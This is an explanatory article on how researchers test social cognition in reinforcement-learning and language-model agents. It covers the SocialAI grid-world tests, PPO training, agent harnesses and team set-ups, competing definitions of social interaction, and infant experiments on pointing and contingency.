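# Testing Social Cognition in Reinforcement-Learning and Language-Model Agents

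## How agents learn, act and meet partners in a test

Social cognition is the set of abilities that people and other animals use to understand one another, such as following a gaze, working out what someone wants and taking turns. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built interactive tests of these abilities for artificial agents, which are programs that receive information about a situation, act on it and then receive the results. Some agents start with no skills and learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. Others run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which have learned from huge amounts of human text before the test begins. In both cases, the researcher wants to know whether the agent responds to its partner or only behaves in a way that happens to look social.

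In *The SocialAI School* (2023), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues put an agent in a simulated room with two closed boxes, one of which gives access to an apple. Another character points to the right box. Opening the wrong box blocks both, so the agent gets only one try. The set-up copies a 2005 experiment in which Behne and colleagues hid a toy from 14-month-old children, who found it by following an adult's pointing finger. An agent that opens the right box may have understood the pointing, guessed correctly (a 50% chance with two boxes), or learned a narrow habit in training that works only for boxes. One successful episode is consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing how the agent learns, what it perceives, who its partner is and what its score should be compared with.

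### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The reward doesn't show which action was right, and it may arrive many steps after the action that led to it. A policy that collects the reward through a shortcut also scores as well as one that collects the same reward as the designer intended, so a high reward on a "social" task is weak evidence of social cognition by itself.

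Many of the tests take place in a grid world, a room of square tiles. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for studying how agents learn to follow instructions, describes the widely used MiniGrid package. Each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball or box, in one of six colours, and the agent earns a reward only if it finishes the task within a step limit. In the apple room, which builds on MiniGrid, the agent receives the seven-by-seven block of tiles in front of it as a set of numbers, along with a record of everything said so far. It can turn, step forward, use an object or utter a sentence from a small template. A few more numbers give the partner's position, gaze and pointing direction, with 0 for "not pointing", so the agent perceives a pointing gesture by reading one number. This makes the test exact and means it takes little computation, but it leaves out the perceptual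 half of the problem that an infant has to solve.

The standard training method in the apple room and its relatives is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The agent acts for a while under its current policy. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse, but it removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round. In symbols, it maximizes

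$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one and $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better than expected the action was. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action that had probability 0.10 and went well: pushing its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain in that round. The restraint matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

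PPO can only reinforce what the agent has already tried. If the partner points only after eye contact, and the apple is the only reward, an agent that starts out moving at random will rarely get that far. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for novelty that keeps the agent trying things in the meantime. The visual version that Kovač and colleagues used is

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = T \tanh\left(\sum_{e \in U(s)} \frac{C}{(N(e)+1)^M}\right)$$

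Here $U(s)$ is the set of different tile contents in view, $N(e)$ is the number of times the agent has seen content $e$ in the current episode, and $T$, $C$ and $M$ are constants. With $M = 1$, content the agent has already seen three times adds a quarter as much to the sum as new content. A second version counts utterances instead of tile contents. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) describes other methods, which reward the agent for inputs that a separate network predicts badly.

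A novelty bonus makes a social test harder to interpret, because a partner that turns, points and talks is one of the most novel things in a bare room, and the agent may seek it out for that reason alone. In an imitation task, Kovač and colleagues found that an agent with a strong bonus usually made the initial eye contact with its partner but then failed to get the apple.

### Acting through text

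A language model turns one text into another and keeps nothing between calls. To make an agent of it, someone has to write a program around it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call this program the harness: it assembles the prompt (the text that goes into the model), interprets the answer, runs any tools and stores what happened. A language-model agent is a large language model in such a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

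$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

The history $h_t$ begins with the task description. The model reads the history and produces an action $\alpha_t$, typically a call to a tool such as a web search. The environment $E$ then returns an observation $o_t$, and the harness appends both the action and the observation to the history. When the history exceeds the model's input limit, the harness shortens it. Unless the harness keeps notes elsewhere, the agent's only memory of a partner is the text still in the prompt.

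The model's weights usually stay the same throughout, and the agent adapts only because the prompt changes. Developers can also train the weights on rewards from such episodes, which van Duijn and colleagues call reinforcement finetuning. This makes language-model agents more similar to reinforcement-learning agents.

For the apple room, Kovač and colleagues translated the grid into sentences like "Right in front of you there is a closed green lockablebox". The prompt contained a few worked examples, the last three steps of the current episode and a cue for the next action. The program then searched the model's answer for one of four phrases, such as "turn left" or "toggle", and if it found none, the agent stood still for that step. Such details affect the scores. One older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, opened a lone box in all ten trials, but succeeded in only 15% of trials with two boxes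 and a partner who named the right colour. Opening a box at random would have succeeded in 50%. In many of the failed trials, the model therefore probably didn't reach and open any box within the fifteen-step limit, so these trials reveal little about how it handled the partner's hint.

Language-model agents can also work in teams, which differ in which agents communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements. Independent agents exchange nothing, and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out tasks and collects results. The orchestrator is a program or model that decides when each agent acts and what it is shown. Decentralized agents all write to each other, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator plus some direct links between agents. *Proxifield* (2026) includes a shared board that every agent reads and writes, and *Know the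 Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) also lists layered teams. Each arrangement affects an individual agent only through what goes into its prompt. In *AgentsNet* (2025), for example, each agent receives its chat history with the latest messages from its neighbours, and replies with one message for each neighbour.

Agents that exchange more messages do not necessarily cooperate more. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents, giving both the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator averaged 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 0.568, while a team of independent agents scored 0.170. An orchestrated team would assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the crafting was necessary.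 The transcript of such a run looks like division of labour, so testers need the single-agent score to see that dividing the task was unnecessary.

### Four kinds of partner

The partner in the apple room is scripted, meaning that it follows rules the experimenter wrote. It waits for eye contact, walks to a spot from which its pointing is unambiguous, and points. Every agent meets the same behaviour, so the experimenter can remove one element, or the whole partner, and know exactly what has changed. Kovač and colleagues chose scripted partners over human or trained ones because scripted partners isolate one social ability at a time. However, a scripted partner reacts only to what its author foresaw, so an agent can learn the script without learning anything about partners in general. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021), who presented an earlier set of grid-world tests in *SocialAI*, list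 partners that adapt to the learner as a future improvement.

Trained partners adapt, since they are learning agents too. But when both sides learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing, and the pair may settle on habits that work only between the two of them. A fair test then needs a partner that the agent never met in training. Training several agents together is also hard enough to limit what researchers can study. Kovač and colleagues attribute the very simple signals and tasks in most work on how agents invent a language to this difficulty.

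A language model can also play the partner. It can answer remarks that a script does not cover, and changing the prompt gives it a new character. But the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, so the experimenter has less control and has to repeat each condition many times. Van Duijn and colleagues describe set-ups in which one model, under three prompts, chooses the agent's actions, works out what happens next and assigns the reward. A subtler risk in such a set-up is that the agent may do well because its partner and judge have the same tendencies as the agent. A different model or a person might find the same behaviour baffling.

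Human partners are the most realistic, at least in principle. But people are slow and expensive, they differ from one another, and nobody can replay the same person for a second agent. They also repair misunderstandings without being asked, so an agent's good score may be partly due to its human partner. A human partner doesn't guarantee a rich exchange either. Kovač and colleagues point to a 2020 project in which Abramson and colleagues built agents to interact with people in a 3D world; the set-up was so complex that it covered only two situations, following instructions and answering questions.

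A scripted partner is usually the best starting point for testing whether an agent responds to its partner at all, because the experimenter can say exactly what there was to respond to only when the partner is scripted. Less controllable partners are needed to test whether the skill is useful outside the laboratory.

### Reading a score

The success rate is the share of episodes that the agent solves. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the success rate of choosing at random. In one task of the 2021 tests, an agent had to find out from other characters which of four doors was the right one. After 30 million steps of training, it left by the right door 25% of the time, which is the chance level for four doors.

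A baseline is a comparison that someone has run rather than calculated. It may be an agent that acts at random or does nothing. For social tests the most useful baseline is an asocial control, which removes the partner from the test or withholds all information about the partner from the agent. Kovač and colleagues trained a copy of their agent that received no input from the other characters. On the four doors it also reached 25%. In another task, where the agent had to hand a thief exactly as many coins as the thief could see, this copy still succeeded 38% of the time. The full agent succeeded 45% of the time, which is much weaker evidence that it understood the thief's view than it would be without that comparison.

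A generalization test measures success in a situation that training did not include. Kovač and colleagues trained their agent on five kinds of object, with a partner pointing to the right one of two. It succeeded in 95.2% of episodes, compared with about 50% expected if it had ignored the partner, so it did use the pointing. They then tested it with two doors. The partner pointed as before, and the agent had already learned to use a door in a room with one door and no partner, but it succeeded in only 45.2% of episodes, no better than guessing. It had learned how to respond when someone points at a box or a lever, but not that pointing shows which object to use more generally. The failure may well have been partly visual, because the network had not seen a pair of doors with a partner beside them. Still, infants follow pointing to things they have never seen anyone point at, and the agent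 did not show that more general skill, which the test was meant to measure.

Testing whether an agent uses a partner's hints requires a suitable chance level. In the text version, the language model GPT-4 found the apple in 75% of 20 trials after the partner named the colour of the right box. An agent issuing random commands succeeded in 5%, mostly because it seldom reached a box, so any agent that can reliably reach a box would beat that figure without using the hint. The proper comparison is 50%, the expected rate for an agent that always opens one of the two boxes but ignores the hint. Such an agent, choosing at random, would get 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 probably did use the hint, though the sample is small. When the worked examples showed the partner's hints only with other objects, such as levers, the rate dropped to 55%, or 11 out of 20. GPT-4 dates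 from 2023 and current models are far stronger, so these figures are more useful for showing how to read such a test than for judging what language models can do now.

### From infant-inspired robots to networks of agents

Roboticists took up these questions before anyone trained agents on a large scale. Developmental robotics, which applies findings about babies' development to robots, produced several calls for socially capable machines, including one by Billard and Dautenhahn in 1999. Deep reinforcement learning became popular around 2015, but most of its early tasks involved navigating and handling objects.

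Social tests for these agents became more common from about 2018. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to model other agents by watching them, and Mordatch and Abbeel had groups of agents develop their own simple language. Most such work looked at how agents invent shared habits from nothing. The SocialAI tests of 2021 and 2023 focused instead on learning customs that already exist, as human infants must.

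In 2023, Park and colleagues used language models to simulate a community whose members organized a party. By 2025, researchers were testing teams of language-model agents, as in *AgentsNet*. By 2026, they could also study public networks such as Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, where no experimenter chooses the partners or writes their rules.

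## What makes an exchange a social interaction

Agents on a network such as Moltbook post and reply to each other, and the transcript can look like a human conversation. Whether they are interacting socially depends on the definition. Sociologists, computer scientists and cognitive scientists have defined social interaction differently, and some of the most common ways of connecting artificial agents meet some of these definitions but not others.

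### Four definitions

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, left unfinished at his death in 1920, the sociologist Max Weber defined action as behaviour to which the person attaches a meaning. Action is social if, because of that meaning, it "takes account of the behaviour of others" and is guided by it. A collision between two cyclists is not social action, but swerving to avoid each other or arguing afterwards is. People who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain are not acting socially, because they are responding to the rain and not to each other.

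Weber also separated social action from mere influence. Someone who copies a neighbour's technique because it is useful is acting on a fact learned about the world, while someone who copies it because it is fashionable is acting with other people in mind. Those people can be absent or unknown, as when shopkeepers accept money because they expect strangers to accept it later. Weber admitted that an observer often can't tell the two kinds of copying apart, and testers of artificial agents face the same difficulty.

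Social action can be one-sided, but Weber required each party in a social relationship to take account of the other. Either party may be wrong about the other's attitude. For example, someone who mistakes a polite colleague for a friend, and treats them as one, still has a social relationship with that colleague.

Weber had only humans in mind, and he treated a machine as an artefact whose meaning comes from the people who make and use it. To apply his definition to artificial agents, testers have to replace "subjective meaning" with something they can look for. Weber's own method makes this substitution easier to justify, because he thought that people do most things out of habit, only half aware of what they mean by them, and that sociologists have to reason as if the meaning were clear.

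According to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who published an account of social action for AI agents in 1998, an agent acts socially only if it treats the other as an agent with goals; attending to the other's behaviour is not enough. His paper *Healing social sciences' psycho-phobia* grounds social action in the individual's beliefs and goals, and builds cooperation and exchange from two basic forms. In goal delegation, an agent counts on another to bring about something it wants. In goal adoption, an agent takes on another's goal as its own. On this account, an agent acts socially when it waits at a door because it expects someone to open it, but not when it times its walk to a door that opens every ten seconds.

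Computer scientists wanted a definition that could guide how they built software. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties: autonomy (running without direct intervention and controlling one's own actions), social ability (interacting with other agents, and possibly people, through some communication language), reactivity (responding in time to changes) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards a goal). In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge required autonomy of every agent and the other three properties only of intelligent ones. He also defined social ability more strictly, as getting things done with others who have their own goals, which may take negotiating, reasoning about those goals, or paying them. The data that millions of computers exchange every day, he pointed out, hardly counts.

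*Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (de Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) defines social interaction by the process between agents. Two or more autonomous agents interact socially when they jointly regulate how each affects the other, none of them loses its autonomy, and the interaction develops a dynamic of its own. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side, though neither wants to, because each keeps responding to the other. If one person drags the other down the corridor, they affect each other strongly, but the interaction is not social because the person being dragged regulates nothing. De Jaegher and colleagues are enactivists, who call a system autonomous when its processes keep one another going, as those of a living body do. No ordinary software agent meets that standard, so the definition is useful for artificial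 agents only with a weaker sense of autonomy, in which each agent controls its own behaviour.

A newer proposal, made for language-model agents, again focuses on the individual. In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue that fluent language does not make an agent social. They define a social agent by the role it plays, which a persona description spells out as traits, values, goals, relationships and commitments. They accept that a persona is not sufficient without norms and memory. However, an agent could stay perfectly in role while talking to a recording, so consistency of character is worth measuring but doesn't show that the agent is responding to anyone.

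### Live partners and recordings

A recording preserves a partner's face, voice and movements and removes only their responsiveness. In an experiment published in 1985, Murray and Trevarthen used recordings to test infants of about two months. Mother and infant sat in separate rooms and saw each other over a two-way video link. After a live exchange, the infant's screen showed a replay of the mother from a happy moment earlier in the session. The infants looked away more and showed signs of distress. However, the sample was very small, and the replay came after live interaction, so fatigue might explain their reaction.

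Later attempts gave mixed results. In 1998 Rochat, Neisser and Marian found no reliable difference between two-month-olds' responses to their mothers live and on replay. In 1999 Nadel and colleagues reported a study that addressed the problem of tiredness by switching from live to replay and back without a visible break. Two-month-olds became less engaged during the replay and re-engaged when the live mother returned, which tiredness doesn't explain. Infants of this age probably notice whether someone is responding to them, but details of the procedure can hide the effect.

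A replay shows whether one party depends on the other's responses. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) designed an experiment, known as perceptual crossing, in which the dependence runs both ways. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along an invisible line, whose ends joined to make a loop. When the cursor touched something, the person felt a tap on a finger. There were three things to touch, and all produced the same tap: the partner's cursor, an object that stayed still, and a lure that followed the partner's cursor at a fixed distance. The lure moved exactly as the partner did. But when a person touched the lure, the partner felt nothing. Participants had to click whenever they thought they were touching the other person. The averages for ten pairs were:

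| Object touched | Share of all contacts | Share of all clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cursor | 52.2% | 65.9% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 15.2% | 23.0% | 1.51 |
| Still object | 32.7% | 11.0% | 0.34 |

Participants clicked on the partner nearly three times as often as on the lure because they touched the partner more often. The last column suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart, since after touching either one, they were at least as likely to click if it was the lure. They still found each other because when two cursors cross, both people feel a tap and turn back to check, so they cross again. When someone touches the lure, only that person turns back, while the partner moves on and takes the lure along.

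Simulations have reproduced the effect with very simple agents. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2008) evolved small neural networks for the task, repeatedly copying the more successful networks with random changes. The agents had little trouble with the moving lure, for the same reason as in the human experiment. The still object was harder, because two agents going back and forth over each other receive much the same taps as an agent going back and forth over something fixed. The evolved agents told a partner from a still object by the length of each tap. A partner moving the opposite way passes sooner, so it feels narrower than a still object of the same size. In a related simulation, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) evolved agents that could tell a live partner from a recording of that partner's movements, a distinction Murray and Trevarthen had tested in infants.

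Interaction can also change what happens inside an agent. *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese, 2020) builds on simulations in which agents with only two neurons evolved together and showed chaotic neural activity. A system needs at least three continuously changing quantities to be chaotic by itself, so the chaos depended on input from the partner. But a regular outside signal can also make a two-neuron system chaotic, which weakens the evidence that the effect is social. To credit the interaction, an experimenter would have to show that a recording of the partner's behavior doesn't have the same effect.

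De Jaegher and colleagues distinguish three roles that interaction can play in social cognition. It can be part of the context, so that changing the interaction changes the cognition. It can enable the cognition, which could not happen without it. Or it can constitute the cognition, meaning that the interaction is itself part of the cognitive process. Perceptual crossing is a good candidate for the constitutive role, since the back-and-forth between the two people did the sorting that neither could do alone. A sceptic can reply that finding a cursor is far from understanding a person, and that each participant still needed the individual ability to notice a tap and turn back. On either view, a high score by a pair of artificial agents may not reflect a skill that either would bring to a new partner.

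### Five hard cases

All four definitions count two friends arguing as a social interaction and exclude two rocks colliding, but many set-ups with artificial agents fall somewhere in between. The verdicts in this table are inferred from what each definition requires, since none of the sources classifies these cases. They use Wooldridge's stricter sense of social ability and, for the definition by de Jaegher and colleagues, the weaker sense of autonomy.

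| Set-up | Weber | Castelfranchi | Wooldridge | De Jaegher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a scripted partner | Possibly, on the learner's side | Possibly, on the learner's side | No | No |
| One model writing both sides of a dialogue | No | No | No | No |
| Two copies of a model taking turns | Possibly | Possibly | If each has its own goals | Doubtful |
| Separate answers put to a vote | No | No | No | No |
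| Agents that see only a group result | Possibly | Possibly, but hard to show | Doubtful | Doubtful |

By Weber's and Castelfranchi's standards, a learner in the apple room acts socially if it takes the scripted partner's pointing as someone showing it the box. The script has no intentions, but one-sided action is enough, and the learner may be mistaken about its partner. A learner that has only found that a certain number predicts the apple is more like the person who picked up a useful technique from a neighbour. The exchange falls short of Wooldridge's standard because the script has no agenda to negotiate over. It falls short of de Jaegher and colleagues' standard because the script's responses were fixed in advance, so it cannot help regulate the exchange. The disagreement matters because so many tests use scripted partners. Those tests can provide evidence only about the learner's half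 of a social interaction.

When one model writes both sides of a dialogue, the exchange is not a social interaction under any of the four definitions, just as a novelist who writes a quarrel has not quarrelled with anyone. The model may carefully track what each character wants, and the conversation may be excellent, but there is no one else whose behaviour the model could take into account.

Two copies of a model taking turns seem clearly different, but sometimes they aren't. A language model writes a dialogue by choosing each message in the light of the earlier ones, so the probability of a whole transcript is

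$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is the message at turn $t$. If both copies have the same instructions and see the same text, calling them in turn multiplies exactly the same probabilities. The result is one writer with an extra program around it. The copies become separate parties when each has something private, such as a lowest acceptable price. Each message then depends on the public conversation and on one party's secret, and each copy has to learn about the other from what the other writes. A single writer who knows both prices can steer straight to a deal, and experiments on simulated conversations have found that such dialogues do look more successful. Sharing the same weights is no obstacle in itself, any more than identical twins are unable to converse. De Jaegher and colleagues would still have reason to hesitate if the harness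 decides who speaks, when, and for how many turns.

Voting is not a social interaction when several agents answer a question separately and a program picks the most common answer. The agents are like people who all open umbrellas when it rains, each responding to the same thing and not to one another. The group can still be more accurate than its members. If three agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. That gain comes entirely from counting the answers. Voting becomes a social interaction only if the agents know about the vote and choose their answers based on what they expect the others to choose.

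The definitions differ most when agents see only a group result, as in a game where everyone picks a number and learns only whether the total was too high. Each agent affects all the others through the total. Weber's shopkeeper similarly deals with unknown people, so an agent that reasons "the others will probably lower their numbers, so I should keep mine" is acting socially by Weber's definition. An agent that lowers its number whenever the total is too high may make the same choices without considering what the others will do. The 1995 definition of social ability excludes both agents because they have no language in which to communicate with each other. It is also hard to see how they could jointly regulate their coupling when their only channel is a number that someone else computes.

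### Tests that the definitions suggest

These disagreements become easier to handle if we treat "social" as a set of properties that an exchange can have to different degrees. The most basic is contingency, which means that one agent's behaviour depends on what its partner does. The live-versus-replay experiments test for contingency. It is easier to test in artificial agents than in infants, because an experimenter can restore an agent to exactly the same state and change only the partner's next move.

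For language-model agents, a full replay is a rather crude version of this test, because recorded replies soon stop fitting the conversation and an agent may react only to the incoherence. Changing one relevant detail is cleaner. If the partner names the left box in one version and the right box in the other, the agent's choices should change accordingly. As with any test of a language model, each version needs many runs. An agent that opens the left box in nine out of ten runs of both versions is ignoring its partner, even if it thanks the partner for the help.

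Mutuality is contingency in both directions, so the experimenter has to vary each agent's behaviour in turn and watch how the other responds. Two agents can easily meet this condition without interacting socially. If a heater and an air conditioner share a room and each has its own thermostat, each will keep changing the temperature that the other responds to. Wooldridge counts a thermostat as a very simple agent, so the room would contain two agents that constantly adjust to each other without any social interaction.

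The thermostats lack directedness at the other as an agent. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the partner's signal the same and changing how reliable it is. Suppose the partner in the apple room points to a box but could not have seen where the apple went. An agent that treats pointing as a simple cue will follow it anyway. One that treats the partner as someone who may or may not know where the apple is should give the pointing less weight. Castelfranchi's account requires this directedness, which also separates Weber's two kinds of imitation. It is also the easiest property to overestimate, since a language-model agent's training data may include the same puzzle.

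The last property is freedom from a fixed script, meaning that the agents can themselves change the course of the interaction, for example by interrupting, switching to a new way of dividing the work, or ending it. An exchange can have all the other properties and still follow a plan that someone else fixed. One test is to delete a message in transit and see whether either agent notices and asks for it again without being instructed to. Repair of this kind matters more for language-model agents than for their predecessors because, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) notes, natural language is open to misreadings that formal agent languages were meant to prevent. It also reports a concern among researchers in the older field of multi-agent systems that many teams of language models lack real autonomy and rich social interaction. In terms of these properties,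 the concern is mostly about the last one, and a team can fall short on it even when every agent responds closely to the messages it gets.

### Whether inner states are needed

One could object that all these tests measure behaviour, which is not enough to show that an exchange is social. Weber's definition depends on what the person means by an action, and Castelfranchi's on beliefs and goals. An agent might respond to its partner, discount a badly informed hint and repair a misunderstanding without meaning or wanting anything, in which case the exchange would only closely imitate social interaction.

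Functionalists reply that to have a belief or a goal is to have a state that arises from certain information, combines with other states and leads to certain actions. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who argued in 1978 that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. They also discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional system", which means anything whose behaviour one can predict by attributing beliefs, desires and good sense to it.

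Castelfranchi's later work gives the functionalist some unexpected support. *Ascribing minds* (2012) argues that social interaction requires people to make assumptions about each other's minds, but that the beliefs and goals they assume may be only implicit in a role or routine. People need only act as if those states were there. A passenger who holds out a ticket to an inspector need not be thinking about what the inspector believes. *Minds as social institutions* (2014) goes further and describes these ascribed minds as conventions that make coordination possible. If human interaction often works this way, requiring explicit beliefs behind every move would exclude a lot of ordinary social life. But these conventions work because the parties share them, and when two language-model agents exchange messages, the human reading the transcript may be the only one ascribing minds.

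The functionalist must also avoid making the test too easy. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because a simpler description of the wiring predicts the same behaviour.

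The beliefs and goals that a tester attributes to an agent should predict something that a simpler account doesn't. The two-door test in the apple room met this standard. If the learner had understood its partner to be showing it which object to use, it should have succeeded there too, but it did no better than chance.

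## Pointing, joint attention and role reversal: the SocialAI tests

Developmental psychologists ask whether infants who follow a pointing finger understand why someone is pointing. The two-door test applies this question to artificial agents. Kovač and colleagues took this test and most of their others from the work of the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner. Knowing what children had to do in the original experiments helps in interpreting an agent's score.

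### The abilities behind the tests

Joint attention means that two people attend to the same thing while each is aware that the attention is shared. Two strangers watching their train leave without them are attending to the same thing, and their attention becomes joint when they look at each other and shrug. Tomasello (2020), in *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, describes joint attention as recursive, because each person attends to the train, to the other's attention to the train, and so on. Infants begin to engage in joint attention at around nine months. Psychologists measure it by counting how often a child looks back and forth between an adult and an object, or tries to get the adult to look.

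Understanding pointing depends on the same ability. A pointing finger indicates only a direction, but it can mean "fetch that", "watch out" or "that one is yours". The observer has to infer what the other person wants them to think. If two people are looking for a ball and one points to a cupboard, the other should conclude that the ball may be inside. Tomasello calls this a socially recursive inference because one person's intention is about another person's thoughts.

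In *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game*, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello ran the experiment the apple-room test is based on, with sixty children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. An adult showed them where a toy was by pointing at a container or by gazing at it in an openly communicative way. The child had to look where the adult looked and also understand that the gesture was relevant to the game. Even the 14-month-olds could do this when the adult pointed. In *Twelve-month-olds’ comprehension and production of pointing*, 12-month-olds mostly found the toy too. Many of them then reversed roles and pointed for the adult, and those who understood pointing were mostly the ones who produced it.

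Tomasello ties roles to cooperation. If one person climbs a tree and accidentally shakes down apples that another picks up, neither has a role. If they set out to collect apples together, one is the climber and the other the gatherer, and each can understand both parts because the parts serve a shared goal. Someone who thinks of an activity this way should learn about the partner's part while playing their own. In 2005, Carpenter and colleagues saw signs of this in 18-month-olds. When an adult tickled an infant's arm, the infant often tickled the adult's arm in return. Infants who had held a toy steady while the adult placed things on it could quickly switch to placing things on it themselves.

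Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, measured how much participants learned about one role by playing the other. In one task, one player pushed a ball into an apparatus and the other redirected it with a finger, which released a reward for both. Both the children, aged three and five, and the chimpanzees coordinated the two roles, but only the children benefited from having played the other role before. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that children form a single "birds-eye-view" of the activity that contains both roles.

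Part of the children's advantage may come from familiarity with the apparatus, since they had already handled it and seen how the ball moved, while the children in the comparison group had not. The chimpanzees were equally familiar with it and didn't benefit, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, unless chimpanzees learn less than children from using a machine. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) makes the broader claim that taking part in activities with shared goals and intentions is the crucial difference between human and animal cognition. Kovač and colleagues regard this as an open question. They use Tomasello's theory because it covers many social abilities and rests on clearly defined experiments, and neither reason depends on apes lacking those abilities.

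The SocialAI tests draw on two of Bruner's ideas about teaching. A pragmatic frame, which Bruner called a format, is a regular pattern of interaction. In peek-a-boo, for example, something always disappears and comes back, whether the adult hides a face or a toy, behind hands or a cloth. Some frames have a slot for new content. A parent who turns the pages of a picture book and says "Look, it's a dog" and then "Look, it's a cat" changes only the last word, so a child who knows the frame can tell which word to learn. Scaffolding is help that the adult gradually withdraws. In a 1976 study by Wood, Bruner and Ross, an adult helped a child learn to build a pyramid of blocks by first connecting blocks to get the child's attention, then handing blocks over, then only making suggestions, and finally just confirming what the child was doing.

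### Six rooms

The 2021 version of SocialAI turned these ideas into six small grid worlds with scripted partners. In three of them, the agent has to get information from a partner. In TalkItOut, it has to leave by the correct one of four doors, which it opens by saying "Open sesame". Two guides tell it which door to use, but one of them lies. A wizard knows which guide is honest, and everyone expects a polite "How are you?" before answering questions. DiverseExit also has four doors, but only one partner, who is one of twelve types. Each type answers only if the agent introduces itself in the right way, which may involve standing close, poking the partner, making eye contact and choosing between two questions. The partner judges only the first attempt. In ShowMe, the partner waits for eye contact, presses the correct one of three switches and leaves. The door then locks again, and the agent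 has to press the same switch.

The other three rooms test imitation, perspective-taking and role reversal. In Dance, a partner performs three moves, about half of them with a spoken phrase, and asks the agent to repeat the performance. In CoinThief, a thief demands all the agent's coins, and the agent has to hand over exactly as many as the thief can see. In Help, a strip of lava separates two players. One tries to leave through either of two locked doors, and the other has to press the switch for the door the first player chose. The agent trains as the player who leaves, and the experimenters then test it as the helper.

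Kovač and colleagues trained three agents on each room: a PPO agent, the same agent with an exploration bonus, and Unsocial PPO, which receives no information about the partner. Each agent had sixteen separate training runs of 30 million steps, followed by a test on 500 fixed episodes. The average success rates were:

| Room | PPO | PPO with exploration bonus | Unsocial PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | 25% | 12% | 25% |
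| DiverseExit | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| ShowMe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dance | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| CoinThief | 45% | 47% | 38% |
| Help, in the untrained role | 12% | 11% | 15% |

In a seventh test, which put the agent in one of the six rooms at random, PPO succeeded 6% of the time, or 8% with the bonus.

The 25% score in TalkItOut and DiverseExit is what picking one of the four doors at random would give, but the agent still had to learn how to leave through a door. When *SocialAI 0.1* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) tested TalkItOut on its own, an agent acting at random left by the right door in only 0.2% of episodes. The trained agent had therefore learned to find a door, stand in front of it and say the password, but it hadn't learned to use the partners. In the same experiment, the normal agent scored 25.9% and a "deaf" agent, which received no language, scored 26.0%.

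Even a crude use of the partners would have raised these scores. In TalkItOut, an agent that asked one guide at random and believed the answer would succeed half of the time. In DiverseExit, an agent that introduced itself to everyone in the same way would get directions from one partner in twelve and could guess with the rest, which gives

$$\frac{1}{12} \times 1 + \frac{11}{12} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.31$$

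The agents didn't reach either of these levels, so they had not found a partial social strategy.

The way the rooms pay out helps to explain why they got stuck. An agent that succeeds after $t$ steps receives

$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}$$

and TalkItOut allows 100 steps. An agent that reaches a door in ten steps earns 0.91 when it is right, which is about 0.23 on average if it guesses. An agent that spends sixty steps questioning everyone and then always picks the right door earns 0.46. Asking is worth it, but only once the agent has mastered the whole sequence. If it greets the wizard without yet knowing what to do with the answer, it has only wasted steps. PPO reinforces what has already paid off, so it settles on guessing.

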